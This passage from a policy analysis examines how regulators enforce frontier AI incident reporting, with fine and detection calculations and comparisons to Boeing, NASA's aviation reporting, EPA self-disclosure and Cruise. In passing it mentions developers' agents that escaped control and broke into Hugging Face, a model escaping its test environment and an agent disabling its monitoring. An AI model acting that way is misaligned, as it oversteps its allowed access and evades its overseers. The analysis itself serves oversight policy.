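California's frontier AI law has no comparable sequence of powers. The state can penalize a developer only if the Attorney General sues, and the limit is $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. If officials at Cal OES suspect that a summary is untrue, they have to persuade the Attorney General's lawyers to take the case.

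New York divides enforcement differently. EconoTimes reports that DIGIT can itself penalize certain failures to file a disclosure statement or pay an assessment, so it needn't involve the Attorney General every time a company misses a registration deadline. The Attorney General can sue over a missing incident report or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

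On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a team for these cases, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, which was still hiring when James announced it. The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals, so it won't spend all its time on the RAISE Act.

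New York's higher fine for later violations could matter if a company hides a series of incidents. If it concealed five and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum fine would total $13 million in New York and $5 million in California. Both are tiny compared with the EU's maximum, but the evidence from five lawsuits would also do a lot of damage to the company's reputation.

Every frontier developer in New York must report critical safety incidents, but the act lets the Attorney General bring civil actions only against large ones. A start-up with a very capable model and less than $500 million in revenue therefore has a duty to report but doesn't face the same threat of a fine.

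### When reporting pays under SB 53

Under SB 53, a developer usually faces no fine for reporting an incident, but a large developer that hides one risks a fine of up to $1 million. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine equals about 18 minutes of revenue.

Such a company will care more about *C*, the private cost of reporting. If no official sanction adds to the cost of being caught, reporting is worthwhile for the company once the probability of detection reaches *C* divided by that cost.

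| Cost of reporting (*C*) | California: $1 million fine | New York: $3 million fine for a later violation | California: $1 million fine plus a $50 million scandal | EU: $900 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 17% | 1% | 0.06% |
| $1 million | 100% | 33% | 2% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | Never pays | Never pays | 10% | 0.6% |
| $20 million | Never pays | Never pays | 39% | 2.2% |

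If reporting would cost the company $5 million, California's fine is too small to make it report, even if it is certain to be caught. One lost contract could easily cost that much, since $5 million is less than 0.02 percent of the company's annual revenue.

The EU column uses the largest possible fine for a company of this size, and a court or the Commission might well impose a much smaller one. Even with a $90 million fine, a report costing $5 million would be worthwhile for the company once the chance of detection reached about 6 percent. California's legislators could get a similar effect by tying fines to revenue, which would help more than hiring a few more inspectors.

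Reporting may also expose a developer to legal claims outside SB 53. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told his office. Other developers may conclude that anything they tell one part of the state could appear in a lawsuit by another. Protection for prompt and candid reports would reduce that fear, but it should not cover the carelessness that led to an incident. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility by reporting quickly.

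### Ways to catch a company without many inspectors

The probability of detection depends heavily on people who don't work for the regulator. If 30 employees know about a hidden incident and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 26 percent. If only three know, it falls to about 3 percent. These figures are correct only if the employees decide independently, but in practice they may share the same loyalty to the company or fear of losing their jobs.

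By this calculation, about 70 people would have to know about an incident to give a 50 percent chance of detection. At that chance, California's fine alone would justify a $500,000 cost of reporting. Protecting whistleblowers can produce about the same chance with only the original 30 people, if it makes each of them 2.3 percent likely to speak. A state can encourage people to speak by answering tips quickly and punishing companies that retaliate, and it does not need officials who can test a model to do either.

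The AI Office opened three channels for outside information when enforcement began. People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through a whistleblower tool, and anyone can use a complaint tool to report providers of AI systems that the office supervises. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, and they could be particularly useful because they may notice that a model's behavior doesn't match the documentation they received.

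Cal OES and DIGIT also accept incident reports from the public, so a victim in Hugging Face's position could alert them without waiting for a developer to identify its agents.

Rules against false statements make these tips more useful because they give officials something simpler to prove. A state might need weeks of testing and several expert witnesses to show that a model is unsafe, but only the published claim and an internal email with the real result to show that a developer lied about a test. New York's rule also covers misleading statements about whether a company complies with its own framework, but a claim of compliance is hard to disprove when the framework is vague.

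Outsiders can make the same comparison using published documents. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safeguard once a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill. If the transparency report puts a new model at that level but doesn't mention the safeguard, any reader can ask what happened to it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this kind of complaint about OpenAI in 2026. Such complaints cost the state nothing to prepare, but only the Attorney General can use them to seek a penalty under SB 53.

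### What secrecy costs, and how states could share reports

Outsiders can't check incident reports or internal-use summaries, because the state laws keep both confidential. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report. If it reduced the cost of reporting from $500,000 to $100,000, a company facing only California's $1 million fine would report at a 10 percent chance of being caught instead of 50 percent. Confidentiality is then worthwhile unless it also pushes that chance below 10 percent by keeping outsiders from catching the company.

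Officials can limit that damage by checking tips against the confidential files. An employee who knows about an incident doesn't need access to those files if an official can look up whether the company reported it. In California, though, whistleblowers' reports go to the Attorney General and incident reports go to Cal OES, so the two offices have to compare their records. New York's Attorney General and DIGIT have the same problem. A weekly phone call between the offices would probably be enough while there are few reports.

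States could also compare records by exchanging confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. DIGIT is part of New York's financial regulator, so it is a natural office to start the exchange. Narayan is especially concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model.

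Because the three states' definitions nearly match, an incident report that reaches one of them should usually reach the others. If New York and Illinois received a report and California didn't, California officials could ask why. They might also learn of an incident sooner, since New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. If Cal OES's two employees couldn't understand a technical summary, someone at DIGIT might already have worked it out.

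Sharing reports between states can't reveal an incident that a company has hidden from all of them. It also gives more people access to sensitive documents, and a description of how a model escaped its test environment could be useful to criminals. Companies might respond by writing shorter and vaguer reports. The states could reduce the risk by first sharing only the developer's name, the date and the type of incident, then asking for the full report when they had a reason to read it. Those details would be enough to spot a missing report, but not to share expertise.

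Narayan argues that New York needs no new law to begin sharing its reports on the platform. Other states may still need legal authority to add theirs, and New York would learn little about missing filings if it were the only state that shared.

### The record up to December 2026

The AI Office has been slow to use its powers. At the start of December, a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des* (2026), an article on a French technology site, reports that the companies replied on November 24 and that neither had received a penalty. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

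California is suing OpenAI under older laws, which shows that a state can pursue a frontier developer even when an incident falls outside the state's AI law. The lawsuit doesn't show that the fines in California's AI law, SB 53, work. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet because their laws haven't taken effect.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful and illegal content online, began similarly. The act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by January, it will have taken about five months, roughly as long as it took with X. The absence of AI Act fines in the first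 four months is therefore weak evidence that the Commission doesn't intend to impose any.

Christoph thinks the early cases made platforms take the Digital Services Act more seriously, because the Commission followed its questions with published findings and sustained pressure. That is plausible, but he gives no measure of how much the platforms changed. The AI Office has a harder job in some ways. The officials who enforced the Digital Services Act could draw on a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases. They could also look at a platform as any user sees it, whereas much of the evidence about escaped agents is in the developers' logs.

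The office can save time by trusting companies that signed the Code of Practice. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information. This gives Meta, the best-known company that hasn't signed, a reason to sign. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both later lost control of agents that broke into other organizations' systems. A signature may justify less scrutiny of a company's paperwork, but it is a poor reason to ask the company fewer questions about incidents.

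A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic could become a trade dispute with the United States, so the Commission may be tempted to accept commitments under Article 93 instead of imposing a fine. This could be a good result for a small office if the commitments included regular access to logs, which would make hidden incidents easier to find. If the company only promised to improve its internal safety culture, the office would still rely on the company's own reports.

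## What self-reporting has done in aviation, pollution control and self-driving cars

Regulators in several older industries have relied on companies' own reports for years. In theory, companies report honestly if the regulator has another way to learn what happened. The experience of aircraft makers, pilots, polluters and robotaxi operators mostly supports this, although some regulators failed to use evidence available to them.

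### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner, and for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Under a system it created in 2005, the FAA authorizes a company, which appoints the employees who act for the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 employees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff investigated the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. That was about one FAA employee for every 35 delegates, and only about half of the office's employees were engineers.

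The FAA let Boeing employees decide on its behalf that parts of a design met the rules, which goes further than the AI laws do. But AI offices also depend on company employees to tell them what needs a closer look.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep the riskiest decisions. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The work the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents on MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

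Some delegates knew things about MCAS that the FAA didn't. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a delegate asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as it later did in both crashes. Boeing made small adjustments but decided that the design violated no real requirement, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

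Not all of these omissions broke the FAA's rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example, much as OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell California about the Hugging Face break-in. The committee thought the case was a strong reason to require disclosure.

Boeing's delegates also had less contact with the FAA than their predecessors, who had each dealt regularly with a particular FAA official. The new system put Boeing managers between the delegates and the FAA, so the FAA had fewer questions to answer but was less likely to hear about problems informally. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

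More FAA engineers would have helped, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor, including on lightning protection for the 787. The fines were also small compared with Boeing's profits. Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement over earlier failings and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the five years in which most of the violations occurred.

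### What the FAA changed

After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of certifying that each new aircraft was fit to fly, for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. It let Boeing resume some of the work in September 2025. Congress passed a reform law in 2020, and the FAA later issued procedures to stop Boeing from interfering with delegates and to help them speak openly to the agency.

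It is harder to tell whether delegates became more independent. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35 percent raised concerns about their independence, according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported to the FAA that it had heard from delegates who doubted that Boeing's internal reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Some delegates also lacked the necessary expertise. Gates reported in The Seattle Times that many of the recent appointees the FAA interviewed had fallen short of its expectations.

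The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also had doubts. Its report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but said it was unclear whether the agency could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX soon after takeoff. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reported more than 300 FAA audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, though FAA policy required only 54. But inspectors chose what to examine partly from their own experience, and they rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involved more than 6,800 processes, some of them done only on other shifts.

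Boeing had data on which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most work that needed redoing. FAA inspectors didn't ask for it when they assessed the plant's risks, and no rule required them to. As in the Gujarat inspection trial, a regulator gained little from more visits without good information about where to look. An AI office with access to a developer's logs could also overlook the most useful data if it read only the logs its staff already understood.

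The FAA still delegates heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* lists this among the continuing obstacles to good oversight, along with trouble recruiting, training and keeping inspectors.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching an airport near Washington, DC, descended too low after a misunderstanding and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain after a similar misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board.

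The FAA responded in 1975 with a program for reporting near misses, and NASA took over handling the reports in 1976. NASA says it acts as an independent third party because people are more willing to report to it than to their employer or to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA protects people who send in aviation safety reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the sender with questions. NASA then removes everything that identifies the sender and returns the part of the form with the sender's name, which serves as proof of filing. It puts the reports that merit fuller analysis into a public database and destroys the originals.

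The FAA also offers limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot

- acted inadvertently;
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years; and
- sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA doesn't pass the pilot's name to the FAA, so the immunity matters only if the FAA learns of the violation another way. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can't be sure that no controller saw it on radar. Reporting takes little effort and protects the pilot if one did. This is close to Kaplow and Shavell's model, with a much lower penalty for those who report and a real chance of detection.

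NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, and *CALLBACK*, the reporting system's newsletter, has since put the figure at more than 10,000 a month. By the end of 2023, NASA had used the reports to send more than 7,400 safety alerts to airports, the FAA and others who could fix a problem. One alert that year concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, so a regulator that only checked compliance would have missed the hazard. The airport still agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use.

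The number of reports can't be used to calculate how often pilots make mistakes, because the share of mistakes they report is unknown and can change. Suppose pilots make 10,000 altitude errors one year and report 20 percent of them, then make 8,000 the next year and report 30 percent. Reports would rise from 2,000 to 2,400 even though errors fell by a fifth. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. NASA received 39 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, mainly because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. ACSF (2026), a safety group for business aviation, says data from its own voluntary reporting program similarly show where risks are concentrated but not how much they have changed.

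An AI office could likewise use near-miss reports to decide which weaknesses to examine, without treating the total as a measure of safety. But it would struggle to match the confidentiality of aviation reporting. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name is hard to trace. With five large developers, a report that an unreleased model had disabled its monitoring could have come from only a few companies, and details of the model's design might reveal which one.

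The immunity would also have to work differently. Pilots mainly fear losing their licenses, whereas AI engineers have no license and mainly fear their employers. GovAI's policy brief suggests trying a safe harbor for developers. This would encourage a company to report but wouldn't protect an engineer who reported without its permission.

### Polluters that turned themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar bargain since the 1990s, with lower fines for companies that disclose their own violations. The EPA can waive the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness.

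Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators took a company's disclosure of violations as a sign that it policed itself well, and shifted enforcement toward other companies. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed justified on average.

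In an earlier, more cautious version of the study, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that had committed to police themselves had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean records, and none at facilities with a history of problems. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every company that reported its own violations would therefore have been too lenient with some of the worst polluters.

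Companies chose whether to disclose, so the comparison isn't an experiment. A new manager who wanted to clean up a plant might have both disclosed old violations and bought better equipment. In that case, the regulator could still learn something useful about a company from its disclosure, but pressing a reluctant company to disclose might not make it cleaner.

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when companies keep such promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to do so.

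Together, the two studies show that a company that discloses a violation tends to receive less scrutiny, even though scrutiny is part of what makes companies keep their promises. The sensible response is to inspect such companies less often without telling them that inspections have stopped. The EU's AI Office faces this problem with companies that signed the Code of Practice, because it has promised them more trust.

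Companies also didn't disclose a representative sample of their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed to the EPA were typically minor compared with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations more often involved a failure to file required reports and less often involved pollution itself.

Companies may have hidden their more serious violations, but there are more innocent explanations. For example, a company can easily find a missing form in its own files, while an inspector may be looking for a leak. Either way, the researchers could see that the disclosures were unrepresentative only because the EPA had found many other violations itself. AI regulators can't yet make this comparison because they have found so few incidents themselves.

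### The part of the crash that Cruise left out

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison to frontier AI. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve self-driving software before companies use it on public roads. In June 2021 the agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. For the most serious crashes, it required a first report within a day and an update after ten days.

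On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's first report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both left out the dragging.

The day after the crash, Cruise staff tried to show officials a video of it over an unreliable internet connection but didn't describe the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported this in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

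California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the full video and received it 11 days after the crash. The car's cameras had recorded the crash and the video was easy to understand, so once one agency had told another about the dragging, they didn't need a whistleblower or a technical expert.

| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
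|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends its permits for driverless cars |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer oversight |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding its robotaxi business |

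The fines came to about $2.1 million, in the same range as those in the state AI laws. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. The company stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned the following month. Cruise had other problems, including high costs, so the false report doesn't fully explain its closure. Still, California could stop a robotaxi company from operating in the state without winning a lawsuit, and it has no comparable power over a frontier developer.

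NHTSA loosened the reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and no longer have to report minor self-driving crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The agency also lost roughly a quarter of its staff that year through buyouts and layoffs, including several people who worked on automated vehicles. The longer deadline probably matters less than the lost staff, since Cruise had ten days to write its second report and still left out the dragging.

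Other people can make up for some of those losses. In the autumn of 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after a news report showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then used cameras on its buses to identify about 20 similar cases. Waymo recalled its software that December. A car can pass a stopped school bus without hitting anything, so an order to report crashes could have missed all of these cases.

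### Whether other ways of finding out kept the reports useful

| Reports | Other ways to find out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegates to the FAA | FAA engineers, who had handed over most of the work | The FAA missed crucial facts about MCAS until after the crashes |
| Pilots to NASA | Radar, controllers and other pilots | Many detailed reports, but no reliable rates |
| Polluters to the EPA | Inspections by federal and state officials | A useful sign of good compliance at facilities with clean records, but mostly minor violations |
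| Robotaxi companies to NHTSA | Video, witnesses and other agencies | Cruise left out the worst part of a crash, and officials learned of it within two weeks |

Reports were generally more useful where the regulator had other ways to learn about problems. Those other sources didn't guarantee an honest first report from Cruise, but they meant that its omission lasted days, whereas the FAA went years without the simulator result. Four cases can't prove that the other sources made the difference, because the cases also differed in other ways. Pilots, for example, had immunity and were reporting their own mistakes rather than problems with a product their employer wanted to sell.

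The Boeing case also shows that a legal right to check a company's work isn't enough. The FAA could have asked more questions about MCAS or done more of the certification work itself. A regulator's other sources of information influence a company only if the regulator's staff use them and the company expects them to.

Unreported problems are harder to find in frontier AI than in these industries. As with inspections, there are too few developers for a good study of whether those that report incidents become safer. If two of five developers reported an incident and then had a better year, luck could easily explain the improvement.

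AI models also change faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same design for decades, so a pilot's report about a confusing alarm can help thousands of later flights. A developer might replace a model before the regulator has finished reading about its faults. The reports would still be useful if the next model had the same faults, but someone would have to test whether it did.

After two airliners crashed, Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others had to give Congress about 600,000 pages of records, but an AI incident may leave nothing for outsiders to see. If an agent quietly disables its monitoring or someone copies a model's weights, there may be no victim who knows to complain and no wreckage to examine. Detection could therefore be much less likely than it was for Cruise, whose crash happened on a city street.

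A developer's logs can record an agent's actions in more detail than any witness could, but only if the company keeps them. Airliners must carry flight recorders, which let investigators reconstruct a crash without relying on the airline's account. The state AI laws have no equivalent rule for agents' logs, so a developer could delete the best evidence of an incident before anyone outside the company knew to ask for it.
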